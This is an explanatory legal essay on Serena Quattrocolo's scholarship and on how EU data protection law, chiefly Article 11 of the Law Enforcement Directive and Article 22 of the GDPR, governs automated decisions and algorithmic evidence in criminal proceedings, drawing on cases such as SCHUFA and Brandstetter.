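# Serena Quattrocolo on data protection law and automated decisions in EU criminal justice

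## What do EU data protection rules say about automated decisions in criminal justice?

Serena Quattrocolo is an Italian professor of criminal procedure who studies the use of algorithms in criminal proceedings. Her subjects include software-generated evidence and computational models that judges may consult when deciding on pre-trial detention. European law protects people affected by such systems in two main ways. Data protection law regulates what authorities do with information about people and restricts fully automated decisions. Fair-trial law, chiefly Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, regulates how a court hears and tests the case against a defendant.

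An undated CV from the University of Piemonte Orientale lists Quattrocolo as full professor of criminal procedural law since October 2016 and dean of the department of law and social, political and economic sciences since November 2019. Its latest entry concerns a 2024 congress, so she may no longer be dean. She previously taught at the University of Turin. In 2021 the justice minister Marta Cartabia appointed her to a board of experts on reforming Italian criminal justice. Her main work on the subject is the book *Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings* (Springer, 2020). Her articles include "Equo processo penale e sfide della società algoritmica" (BioLaw Journal, 2019), on the fair criminal trial in an algorithmic society, and "Forecasting the future while investigating the past" (2021), on pre-trial detention. She also wrote "Technical Solutions for Legal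 Challenges" (Global Jurist, 2020) with three co-authors, about equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a real chance to present its case and contest the other side's evidence.

### Two instruments

The EU regulates personal data through two main laws, both adopted in 2016. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the general rules. The Law Enforcement Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (European Parliament and Council, 2016), covers personal data that police, prosecutors and other "competent authorities" handle to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences.

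The split dates from before the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, when EU law had three "pillars". Police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters was separate from the internal market and had lighter judicial oversight. Lynskey (2019), in *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law*, shows that data protection law still follows this division. The 1995 Data Protection Directive did not cover cooperation in criminal matters, and a 2008 Framework Decision covered only data exchanged between Member States. A declaration annexed to the Lisbon Treaty's final act acknowledged that the field might need specific rules because of its nature. The legal form also matters, because a regulation applies directly in every Member State, whereas a directive requires each state to write the rules into its own law. States may give people more protection than the Law Enforcement Directive requires.

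Which instrument applies depends on who is processing the data and for what purpose. A police force is a competent authority, and the directive governs its crime-related work. This includes policing demonstrations and riots, and steps that officers take before they know whether an incident is a crime. If the same force uses data for another purpose, such as Lynskey's example of a transfer to medical or social services, the GDPR applies. The directive's preamble names "judicial authorities" alongside the police, so prosecutors and criminal courts are also competent authorities, and the directive covers their handling of criminal cases.

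A private software supplier can fall under both the GDPR and the directive at once. Usually it works on a police force's behalf, which makes it a "processor". A contract or other legal act must then bind the supplier to follow the authority's instructions, and the directive's provisions on processors apply. Lynskey describes one example, PredPol, a crime-prediction application that ran on central servers and that police forces used through a web browser. The GDPR still governs anything a supplier does with personal data outside such work. A supplier becomes a competent authority itself only if national law entrusts it with public powers for criminal-law purposes. Lynskey reports some doubt over whether this requires separate legislation.

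Neither law covers national security or anonymous information. The boundary between national security and policing is unclear, and Lynskey suggests that a government might present the policing of a political protest as a security matter. Lynskey also considers it uncertain whether predictive policing tools process personal data in the legal sense. PredPol, for example, forecast the place and time of crimes from three variables: the type of crime, its location, and its date and time.

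### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

In Article 11, the European Parliament and Council required Member States to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if they have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect that person. States may authorise such decisions by law, subject to conditions. Two further paragraphs cover sensitive data and discrimination.

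The directive does not define "decision". Recital 38, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, refers to a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. This wording suggests a judgement about the individual, which would exclude a program that merely assigns case numbers. The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled, under the GDPR, on whether a score that one body produces for another can itself be a decision.

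The directive does not define "solely" either, but a decision is usually considered solely automated if no person takes a meaningful part in making it. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, and the preamble mentions reliability, behaviour, location and movements as examples. A risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, flee or miss a hearing, therefore profiles that person. Article 11's general prohibition applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not forbid profiling in itself.

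The decision must also be one that has an adverse legal effect on the person or "significantly affects" them. An order that keeps a suspect in custody plainly has an adverse legal effect, while an order for release would ordinarily have a favourable one. The second condition, which does not include the word "adverse", covers practical consequences that leave the person's legal position unchanged.

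Only EU or national law that binds the controller can authorise an exception. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data, such as the police force. Under Recital 33, this law need not be an act of parliament unless the state's constitution requires one. It must still be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee how it will apply to them. It should also specify at least its objectives, the data and purposes involved, and procedures for keeping the data intact and confidential and for destroying them. The suspect's consent cannot replace such a law. Under Recital 35, consent should not serve as the legal ground for the processing, because a person who has to comply with an authority's demand has no free choice.

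Under Article 11, the authorising law must contain appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller. This right belongs to people subject to lawful decisions that are solely automated. If an officer really weighs the case before deciding, the decision is not solely automated and Article 11(1) does not apply. Because the intervention must be "on the part of the controller", the reviewer comes from the authority that ran the system, and the article does not require review by an outside body.

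Stricter conditions apply to the special categories of data in Article 10. A solely automated decision may not be based on them unless suitable measures protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The categories are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data that identify a person; and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Recital 37 gives examples of safeguards for processing such data in general, including stricter rules on staff access and a ban on passing the data on.

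Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of those same categories. It has no exception for profiling authorised by law, and profiling can breach it even when a human makes the decision. Because the directive's wording refers to the result, nobody has to prove that the authority meant to discriminate.

### What recital 38 adds

Article 11 contains no right to an explanation or to challenge the decision. Recital 38 mentions both. It calls for safeguards that include specific information for the person and a right to human intervention, through which the person should be able to state a view, receive an explanation of the outcome, or contest it. On that wording, these are things that human intervention should make possible, not separate entitlements.

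Recitals guide the interpretation of a directive's articles, but they do not create rights by themselves. A national legislature can therefore copy Article 11 and mention only human intervention. A court interpreting the national rule may still use recital 38 to work out what that intervention must achieve.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR's counterpart is Article 22, which uses much of the same vocabulary but takes the form of an individual right and allows more exceptions.

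| | Article 11, Law Enforcement Directive | Article 22, GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Duty of Member States to prohibit the decision | Directly applicable right not to be subject to the decision |
| Exceptions | Authorisation by EU or national law | Necessity for a contract; authorisation by EU or national law; explicit consent |
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards in the authorising law, at least human intervention | For contract and consent: at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision. For authorisation by law: suitable measures in that law |

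Lynskey points out that the directive omits certain "due-process" safeguards for automated decisions, which the table shows are the rights to express a view and to contest the outcome. But the GDPR expressly guarantees those rights only where the decision is based on a contract or on consent, and neither basis is available under Article 11 of the directive. Where a statute authorises the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR requires suitable measures without listing any, while Article 11 requires at least human intervention.

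Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, which would reword the article to allow solely automated decisions when specific conditions are met. The digital rights network EDRi, in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several national governments also wanted to keep the existing structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, therefore kept Article 22 as both a prohibition and a right.

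The compromise accepted one clarification, about contracts. Under the Council of the EU's draft mandate of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

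The proposal had not become law by early December 2026. The Council, which represents the national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which should happen in February, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in the Parliament's talks over a split within the EPP, its largest group.

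The proposal would have little direct effect on criminal justice in any case. It would not amend the Law Enforcement Directive, and Article 11 of that directive has no contract exception to widen.

### Courts

The directive applies to criminal courts, but two provisions adjust it to judicial work. One is Article 18, which covers personal data in a judicial decision, record or case file processed during criminal investigations and proceedings. For these data, Member States may provide that people exercise their rights to information, access, rectification, erasure and restriction of processing under national law. A defendant who wants to see data in the case file may therefore have to use the code of criminal procedure rather than send a data protection request. Article 18 does not mention Article 11, which contains the rule on solely automated decisions, so it does not let states relax that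 rule.

Each Member State has an independent data protection authority. To protect judicial independence, Article 45 bars that authority from supervising what courts do with personal data when they act in their judicial capacity. States may extend the exemption to other independent judicial authorities, which can include public prosecutors. A judge must still comply with the national version of Article 11, and a person who alleges a breach has to raise it before a court.

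Several recitals in the European Parliament and Council's text keep data protection from interfering with the trial. The duty to keep data accurate requires the file to record correctly what a witness stated, whether or not the statement is true. The right to rectification should not allow anyone to change the content of testimony. More broadly, Recital 26 treats fair processing of data as "a distinct notion from the right to a fair trial", so an authority can process data fairly and still fail to provide a fair trial.

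### Italy

Italy implemented the directive through Legislative Decree 51 of 18 May 2018, and Article 8 of the decree corresponds to Article 11 of the directive. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have negative effects on the person, unless EU law or specific provisions of national law authorise them. Those provisions must contain adequate safeguards, and the person always has the right to obtain human intervention from the controller. Like the directive, Article 8 does not mention an explanation or a right to contest the decision. It also bars decisions based on special categories of data unless adequate protective measures are in force.

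The last paragraph of the Italian Article 8 prohibits profiling aimed at discrimination, whereas Article 11(3) of the directive prohibits profiling that results in it. On a literal reading, a tool that disadvantages an ethnic group without anyone intending it would breach the directive but might not breach the Italian provision.

The ban on discriminatory profiling is also the only part of Article 8 that carries a criminal penalty. Under Article 43 of the decree, a person who breaches the ban faces one to three years in prison if they acted for profit or to cause harm and harm resulted, unless the conduct amounts to a more serious offence. An authority that makes a fully automated decision without legal authorisation breaches the first paragraph of Article 8, but Article 43 does not make that a crime.

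## Does data protection law let a defendant test algorithmic evidence?

The rules described so far mainly concern decisions, but Palmiotto (2020) points out in *Regulating Algorithmic Opacity in Criminal Proceedings* that software in criminal proceedings mostly supplies evidence. A breath analyser, a DNA program or a tool that copies the contents of a phone produces a result, and a judge decides how much weight to give it. A defendant who disputes the result needs a way to find out how the software produced it. Data protection law might offer one, since it entitles people to information about how others use their data. Quattrocolo treats data protection law as part of the legal framework but relies mainly on the right to a fair trial.

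### One foundation among several

Quattrocolo (2022), in *Giustizia penale e Intelligenza Artificiale*, names the laws that already limit AI in criminal proceedings: the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive and national constitutions. She sees them as fixed points within which legislators can develop proper rules. She does not say which provisions of the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive she means, and she leaves open whether the existing framework is complete and adequate.

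Quattrocolo is more specific about the limits of privacy in an earlier article, *An introduction to AI and criminal justice in Europe* (2019). She calls the GDPR one of the most comprehensive regulations in the world, but adds that privacy "is not an absolute right". The state can lawfully limit it to protect other fundamental interests, including the prosecution of crime. The GDPR's preamble contains the same principle.

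If police hack a suspect's phone with a valid warrant, a privacy complaint would probably fail, but the hacking software may still have copied or dated the messages wrongly. Quattrocolo therefore treats trial fairness as a separate issue, because the defence may be unable to challenge the accuracy of tools whose workings are hidden. In *Technical Solutions for Legal Challenges*, she and her three co-authors likewise urged lawyers to shift their attention from possible violations of privacy to possible violations of equality of arms. They expected the remedies to be mainly technical, such as methods for checking whether digital evidence from mobile devices is complete and correct.

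### Transparency and source code

Quattrocolo (2019), in *Equo processo penale e sfide della società algoritmica*, uses the example of a smart refrigerator. It switches on whenever the room gets warmer, which happens when people are there, so its data could help investigate a murder in that room. No human recorded those data, and she asks whether a defendant can contest their accuracy at all.

Quattrocolo starts by assuming that nobody can disprove an algorithm's output without access to its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. If so, the prosecution knows far more than the defence. Courts have faced milder versions of this imbalance since they began to rely on experts, and DNA profiling and brain scans each revived it. The prosecution usually has better science and far more money. Quattrocolo considers algorithmic evidence the most extreme case because the defence may have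 no way to criticise the result.

The most obvious remedy is transparency. If designers make software transparent, others have a better chance of confirming or disproving its results. Quattrocolo sees this idea behind the GDPR and, "in some respects", the Law Enforcement Directive. For the directive, she cites Article 20 and does not mention Article 11. Article 20 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, on data protection by design and by default, requires authorities to build data protection principles into their systems. It gives a defendant no right to inspect those systems.

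Quattrocolo also worries that transparency seems to have become the only decisive test of legitimacy in automated data processing, and that it seems to be insidiously replacing legality, the requirement that authorities act on a legal basis and within its limits. She does not develop the point, but an earlier passage in the article suggests why it matters to her. Prosecuting authorities began using hacking software mostly without dedicated legislation, relying on the rules for wiretaps. Publishing how such a program works would not supply the missing legal basis. Article 11 of the directive still requires a law authorising solely automated decisions, so the directive itself does not replace legality with transparency, at least for those decisions.

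Quattrocolo finds that access to source code would often not solve the problem. A defendant who obtains the code still needs an expert to interpret it. Even open-source code, which anyone may read, may not allow a particular result to be checked later unless the designers built the program to show how it turned inputs into outputs. Investigators can seldom use open-source tools for covert surveillance anyway, because covert tools depend on secrecy. If a program uses machine learning, adjusting itself as it processes data, even its developers may be unable to validate a result afterwards.

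Giulia Lasagni and Giuseppe Contissa also argue, in their chapter of *Facilitating Judicial Cooperation in the EU* (2025), that an effective challenge to an individual decision requires the datasets and processing methods as well as the code. They add that the parties and the judge usually cannot see the dataset, and that intellectual property rights may block disclosure of the code.

Still, source code has helped defendants. In a series of Minnesota cases that Palmiotto describes, defendants obtained the code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath analyser. An analysis found that power surges and interference from mobile phones could cause errors that the machine failed to detect. In 2015 a partial inspection of the code of STRmix, a DNA program that several countries use, also revealed errors. These examples are compatible with Quattrocolo's view, since she doubts that code is sufficient but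 does not deny that it is useful.

Sometimes the defence cannot even identify the software. Palmiotto's example is Exodus, a hacking program Italian law enforcement used. Outside researchers discovered that its designers had built it to do things Italian law did not permit. Palmiotto thinks a defendant probably could not have learned the program's name, maker or technical features.

### Why Quattrocolo turns to equality of arms

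The European Court of Human Rights developed the principle of equality of arms from Article 6 of the Convention, which does not mention it expressly. The principle does not give both sides identical powers, and a prosecutor will always have some that a defendant lacks.

Quattrocolo takes her standard for a real chance to contest the other side's case from *Brandstetter v. Austria* (1991). A senior public prosecutor's office made a submission to an appeal court, but the defence did not receive a copy and could learn of it only by staying vigilant and making its own enquiries. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because both sides must have the opportunity to know and discuss each other's submissions and evidence. An "indirect and purely hypothetical possibility" of commenting on the prosecution's argument is not enough. By the same reasoning, a defendant who receives a program's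 output but cannot find out how the program produced it has only a hypothetical chance to contest it.

The second case, *Bykov v. Russia* (2009), concerned a conversation recorded with a radio-transmitting device during a covert police operation. Quattrocolo quotes the test the Court applied. The Court considers whether the defendant could challenge the authenticity of the evidence and oppose its use. It also considers the quality of the evidence, including whether the way the authorities obtained it casts doubt on its reliability or accuracy.

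The Court found that the recording violated Bykov's right to private life under Article 8, because procedural safeguards were lacking, but that using the evidence at trial did not violate Article 6. This supports Quattrocolo's distinction between privacy and fairness. It also means that defendants cannot count on Article 6 to exclude evidence, even when the police obtained it in breach of the Convention.

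Neither case involved an algorithm, so Quattrocolo argues by analogy. She cautiously concludes that the inability to verify an algorithm's output afterwards may amount "in embryo" to a breach of Article 6(1), whether or not the authorities also violated someone's privacy. Rules on evidence are traditionally a matter for national law. She also cites *Svetina v. Slovenia* (2018), in which the Court noted that the conviction did not rest on the results of an unlawful phone search. An unverifiable output would therefore probably matter most when the conviction depends on it.

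Palmiotto reaches a similar position through Article 6(3)(d), the right to examine witnesses. The Strasbourg court interprets "witness" broadly, and Palmiotto argues that the term can cover algorithmic evidence used at trial or on appeal if a conviction could be based on it to a material degree. On this approach, the defence must be able to test whether a program's output is truthful and reliable, as it would test a person's testimony.

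### Explanation and justification

A defendant may follow every step of a calculation and still not know whether the method was sound. Quattrocolo therefore distinguishes explanation from justification, following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. An explanation shows a later reviewer how the process led from inputs to outputs, and clear mathematical language is enough to provide one. Justification also requires a scientific theory valid enough to establish a causal relationship between the inputs and the outputs.

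Quattrocolo connects the distinction with three layers of complexity that she thinks lawyers should not confuse: the scientific theory, its translation into an algorithm, and the algorithm's automated operation.

The theory behind an algorithm must meet minimum standards of validation in its scientific community. Quattrocolo takes these standards from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court set criteria for admitting scientific evidence. Courts elsewhere have also adopted these criteria. Someone must then encode the theory correctly, and others must be able to review and challenge the encoding. Automation makes the algorithm faster and lets it handle more data, but a person could apply the same algorithm by hand, so a faulty theory is faulty whether or not a computer applies it.

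The Minnesota breath analyser shows the difference between explaining a result and justifying it. It measured alcohol in the breath and multiplied the figure by 2,100 to estimate alcohol in the blood. According to Palmiotto, the true ratio varies from person to person. For someone whose ratio is 1,800, the machine would overstate blood alcohol by about 17% (2,100 divided by 1,800 is 1.17), even with faultless code. Access to the code would explain the reading by revealing the multiplication, but it would not show whether 2,100 was justified for that defendant, which is a question of physiology.

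### What the access rights cover

Data protection law gives a defendant an explanation at most, and the GDPR provides for a fuller one than the directive does. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people find out whether a controller makes solely automated decisions about them. If so, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

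Article 14 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, the Law Enforcement Directive, contains no such item. It covers the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the categories of data, the recipients, the storage period, the person's rights to correction and complaint, the data themselves and any available information about their origin. A suspect could use it to learn that the police hold a photograph and where it came from, but it does not entitle the suspect to know how facial recognition software compared that photograph with another.

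Member States may restrict even this access where necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect the rights of others. The authority that refuses access must normally give written reasons, but it may withhold them if they would defeat the purpose of the restriction. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check the processing. The data protection authority need only tell the person that it has carried out the necessary checks and that they have the right to go to court.

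The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the GDPR's version of the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. But the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

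The Court ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller might satisfy it by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. The main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

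The Court held that a controller claiming that information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which must weigh the competing interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. Austria therefore cannot apply a provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

A criminal defendant can make only limited use of this judgment. The Court based the right to an explanation on the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved", which Article 14 of the directive lacks. The explanation is also meant for a layperson. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, the values given to her data, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so she could verify the information. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal as the standard. It also did not require the agency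 to show that its scores predict whether people pay their bills, which would be closer to justification in Quattrocolo's sense.

The procedure for trade secrets may be more useful. In its reasoning on disclosure, the Court draws on Article 47 of the EU Charter, which protects the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. A criminal court could likewise examine secret code and order full or partial disclosure. But if only the judge saw the code, the defence still could not contest it, which would fall short of the standard Quattrocolo takes from *Brandstetter*.

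Palmiotto doubts that evidence from an algorithm falls under Article 11 of the directive, because the later decision, rather than the evidence, affects the person. On this view, the directive offers less transparency because it links transparency to privacy, which criminal proceedings restrict considerably. Palmiotto therefore looks to criminal procedure law for a remedy, as Quattrocolo does.

### Judges and Article 189

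A chance to challenge evidence does little to help a defendant if the judge assumes computers are right. Quattrocolo describes how this could happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The prosecution presents results from the best available technology, and the defence lacks the information to cast convincing doubt on them. Without concrete objections, the judge may see no reason to question the data and may come to believe they are accurate. She thinks the risk is greatest in legal systems where producing evidence is largely up to the parties.

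In 2022, Quattrocolo returned to the danger and compared it with "legal proof", a system in which the legislator fixes the weight of each type of evidence in advance. Modern judges are free to assess evidence for themselves, but a misplaced belief that the machine is infallible could take that freedom away in practice, even without a statute.

The safeguard she points to in Italian law is Article 189 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which governs types of evidence that the code does not regulate. Before admitting such evidence, the judge must hear both sides and assess what it can prove. With facial recognition, for instance, the judge would have to ask whether the system identifies a person or only finds similarities between two images, whose origin and quality may be uncertain. The answer depends on that system's technical features.

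This check comes before the court weighs the evidence at the end of the trial, and it applies whether or not the software processes personal data. But it covers only new types of evidence. Quattrocolo explains that the legislator has made the assessment once and for all for types the code already regulates. Hearing both sides also does not in itself give the defence the source code, the data or an expert, so a judge could hold the required discussion while only the prosecution understood the system.

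## Which police and court decisions does the ban on solely automated decisions reach?

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so its reach depends on how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. Quattrocolo approaches the problem through judges' discretion. Her Italian paper of 2019 names neither Article 11 nor Article 22 of the GDPR, and an English paper of the same year mentions Article 22 in a footnote about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. But both papers discuss how judges may lose their discretion, and her answer poses a problem for a rule that depends on automation.

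### The algorithm and the machine

Quattrocolo uses "algorithm" in a wide sense, taken from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, to mean a fixed procedure for turning input data into a desired output. The procedure need not be software, so a clerk who adds up points on a paper form and looks up the total in a table is also running an algorithm. She compares algorithms with the syllogism, the traditional form of judicial reasoning, because both link a set of starting facts to one precise consequence.

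Many lawyers fear that AI will deprive courts of their discretion. Quattrocolo replies that they should suspect the algorithm rather than the machine, a distinction she considers more than a formality. She accepts that full automation, without any human intervention, can suppress discretion and may harm the rights of the defence. But the algorithm's own characteristics can also suppress discretion, even when a person operates the algorithm.

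Quattrocolo does not object to algorithms as such, and she understands the aim of using them to exclude arbitrariness, such as personal bias and mental shortcuts. But in her view judges need discretion because the community has to understand and accept their decisions, which matters more to her than consistency. She thinks legislators can regulate how algorithms and human intuition interact so that some discretion remains. Otherwise it may pass to the designers. In a program with fixed if-then rules, discretion lies in the code that experts wrote, and in a machine-learning system it lies in the choice of training data.

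Quattrocolo's Italian article discusses a 2018 case in which a court in the District of Columbia considered SAVRY, an algorithm for assessing the risk that a young person will be violent. The tool was not digital, and only a professional could administer it. The defence challenged it under the *Daubert* criteria for scientific evidence, and the court barred the use of the violence-risk assessment in that case. Quattrocolo concludes that lawyers face two separate risks. One is that a formula replaces individual judgement, which courts can counter by testing the underlying theory under *Daubert*. The other comes from computation and the opacity it brings, and she would assess this risk against the right to a fair trial, equality of arms and the presumption of innocence.

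Quattrocolo's argument implies that "solely" is a poor test for which decisions Article 11 should cover, although she does not draw this conclusion in these passages. Suppose a regulation tells officers to fill in a paper form and impose a travel ban whenever the total reaches 8. The officers have no choice to make, but Article 11 does not apply because no automated processing takes place. If software does the same sum and imposes the travel ban, Article 11 does apply. In both cases, the suspect loses the chance of having a person decide otherwise.

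The distinction still makes some sense. A computer applies an algorithm to far more cases than a person could, so a mistake in an automated system can affect many more people before anyone notices.

### How much human involvement is enough?

Under the EU's guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human touched it. Otherwise, an authority could avoid the ban by having someone click "approve". *Automated decision making and Article 22 GDPR* describes the guidance as endorsing a "non-strict" concept of solely automated decisions. The guidance came from the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced. According to Lynskey, the Working Party considered the guidance relevant to Article 11 of the directive too, though with "important caveats and specifications".

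Lynskey applies the test to the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, England, developed with researchers at the University of Cambridge. HART estimated a suspect's risk of reoffending, and custody officers could offer people at moderate risk a place on a rehabilitation programme. The developers used about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Of the tool's 34 predictors, 29 concerned the suspect's offending history, and the others included age, gender and postcode.

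The developers designed HART to advise officers, who kept the final decision. Lynskey argues that if officers leave risky decisions to the tool, consciously or not, those decisions are automated in practice. HART's accuracy in 2012 was 62.8%, and its developers had deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than underestimate it. Officers who always followed it would have treated many low- and medium-risk people as high-risk.

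Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, agrees that whether human involvement was meaningful can only be judged case by case. But Biber doubts that human review achieves much by itself, since a person cannot check everything a data-mining system has done and may notice only obvious failures.

Another response is to rely less on the category of solely automated decisions. *When is a decision automated?* proposes a taxonomy of automated decision-making that would help identify which fundamental rights and sector-specific laws are at stake. Quattrocolo took a similar approach in 2022, writing that lawyers need to understand a program's main characteristics before they can judge whether it is reliable, useful and compatible with fundamental rights.

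### One score, three procedures

In an invented example of how Article 11 would work, a program rates a suspect 8 out of 10 for flight risk, and the suspect could be banned from leaving the country as a result.

(a) **The system acts alone.** At a score of 8, it enters the travel ban in the border police's database. The ban rests on an evaluation of the suspect's likely behaviour, it has an adverse legal effect, and no human takes part. Article 11 prohibits it unless EU or national law authorises such decisions and provides appropriate safeguards. If a law does so, the suspect can ask the authority to have a person review the ban. Lynskey writes that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision.

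(b) **An officer approves every score unread.** The officer formally imposes the ban but contributes nothing to the decision, so on Lynskey's approach it is still solely automated and the same conditions apply. This is hard for the suspect to prove because the police hold the best evidence: how long officers spend on each file, what information they can see and how often they reject a score. Article 24 of the directive requires authorities to keep records of their processing, including any profiling. But Lynskey points out that Article 13, on the information that people must receive, does not expressly require authorities to reveal that automated decision-making exists.

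(c) **A judge weighs the score and writes reasons.** The judge also considers the suspect's job, family and past attendance at hearings, and explains why a ban is necessary. This is a human decision, so Article 11(1) does not prohibit it. The separate prohibition on discriminatory profiling still applies to the program. Written reasons are good but not conclusive evidence that the judge took a real part in the decision. A judgment that merely repeats the score and calls the risk high would closely resemble the officer's approval.

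Pressure on the judge could also narrow the gap between (b) and (c). Quattrocolo warns that when software predicts how courts will rule, the public may expect judges to follow the prediction, and judges may feel uncomfortable departing from it. A high risk score could have a similar effect, especially if the judge would take the blame for releasing someone who then fled.

### Can the score itself be the decision?

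In the example so far, the travel ban is the decision and the score is a step towards it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a score can itself be a decision under the GDPR.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data and the scoring, but the agency gave only a general account and withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

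The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to obtain an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender would have to provide one, but it usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already read the concept of an automated decision broadly in April 2023. Biber reports that it found several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to be automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and estimating the probability that a driver had committed fraud.

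There are good reasons to apply the reasoning in *SCHUFA* to the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 shares the GDPR's key wording, and an authority could otherwise avoid the ban by having one office produce a score and another act on it. In *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues cite the judgment to question the view that a system falls outside Article 11 whenever a human makes the final decision.

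But the two laws differ. In *SCHUFA* the Court relied partly on the statement in the GDPR's preamble that a decision "may include a measure", words that Recital 38 of the directive omits. The Court also wanted to protect the right to information about the logic involved, a right that the directive's article on access does not contain. And when one police force both calculates the score and acts on it, a court can examine the whole procedure without treating the score as a separate decision.

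The case for extending the *SCHUFA* reasoning is therefore strongest when one body produces the score and another relies on it. In variant (c), the outcome would then depend on how much weight the judge gave the score in practice. The referring court in *SCHUFA* had found that a poor score led to refusal of a loan in almost all cases. A judge who regularly departs from the program's ratings does not rely on them to that extent. If judges almost always followed the ratings, producing the score could need its own legal authorisation under Article 11, however carefully each judge wrote the reasons.

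### Screening air passengers

The Court of Justice had gone further in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a case about airline passengers. Under a separate 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to national authorities, which compare it with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive already prohibited authorities from taking harmful decisions about someone based only on the automated result.

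The Court interpreted it in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and ruled that the authorities may not use self-learning AI that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention. A person must also review each match individually, by non-automated means, and clear and precise national rules must guide that review. This review is needed because, according to figures before the Court, at least five out of six people whom the automated screening picked out in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches.

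These limits apply to passenger data and do not automatically extend to a flight-risk program. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues cite the judgment for the wider point that states must interpret the Law Enforcement Directive consistently with the Charter. The judgment fits Quattrocolo's argument better than Article 11 does, because the Court regulated the algorithm itself as well as requiring a human to check its results.

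### Predictive policing

Quattrocolo leaves policing out of her study. She explains that criminal proceedings can begin only after someone has allegedly committed a crime, whereas surveillance and prevention come earlier. She adds that prevention tends to escape precise regulation, and that strict limits would make it less effective.

Quattrocolo still comments briefly on predictive policing. Italian newspapers had celebrated X Law, a program that used statistics to direct patrols, after it led to an arrest. She warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling, because police send more officers to areas the software flags, and more officers make more arrests there. She also mentions a 21-month trial in which an algorithm was 1.4 to 2.2 times as accurate as specialist analysts, but notes that two of the researchers had co-founded the company that would sell it.

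The Law Enforcement Directive covers prevention as well as prosecution, so it applies to people whom Quattrocolo's study leaves out. She prefers fair-trial law, but someone whom the police watch because of a prediction and never charge has no trial at which to contest the software. Data protection law therefore matters more to that person than to a defendant, although Quattrocolo points out in her Italian article that the right to private life also limits how investigators may analyse and profile data.

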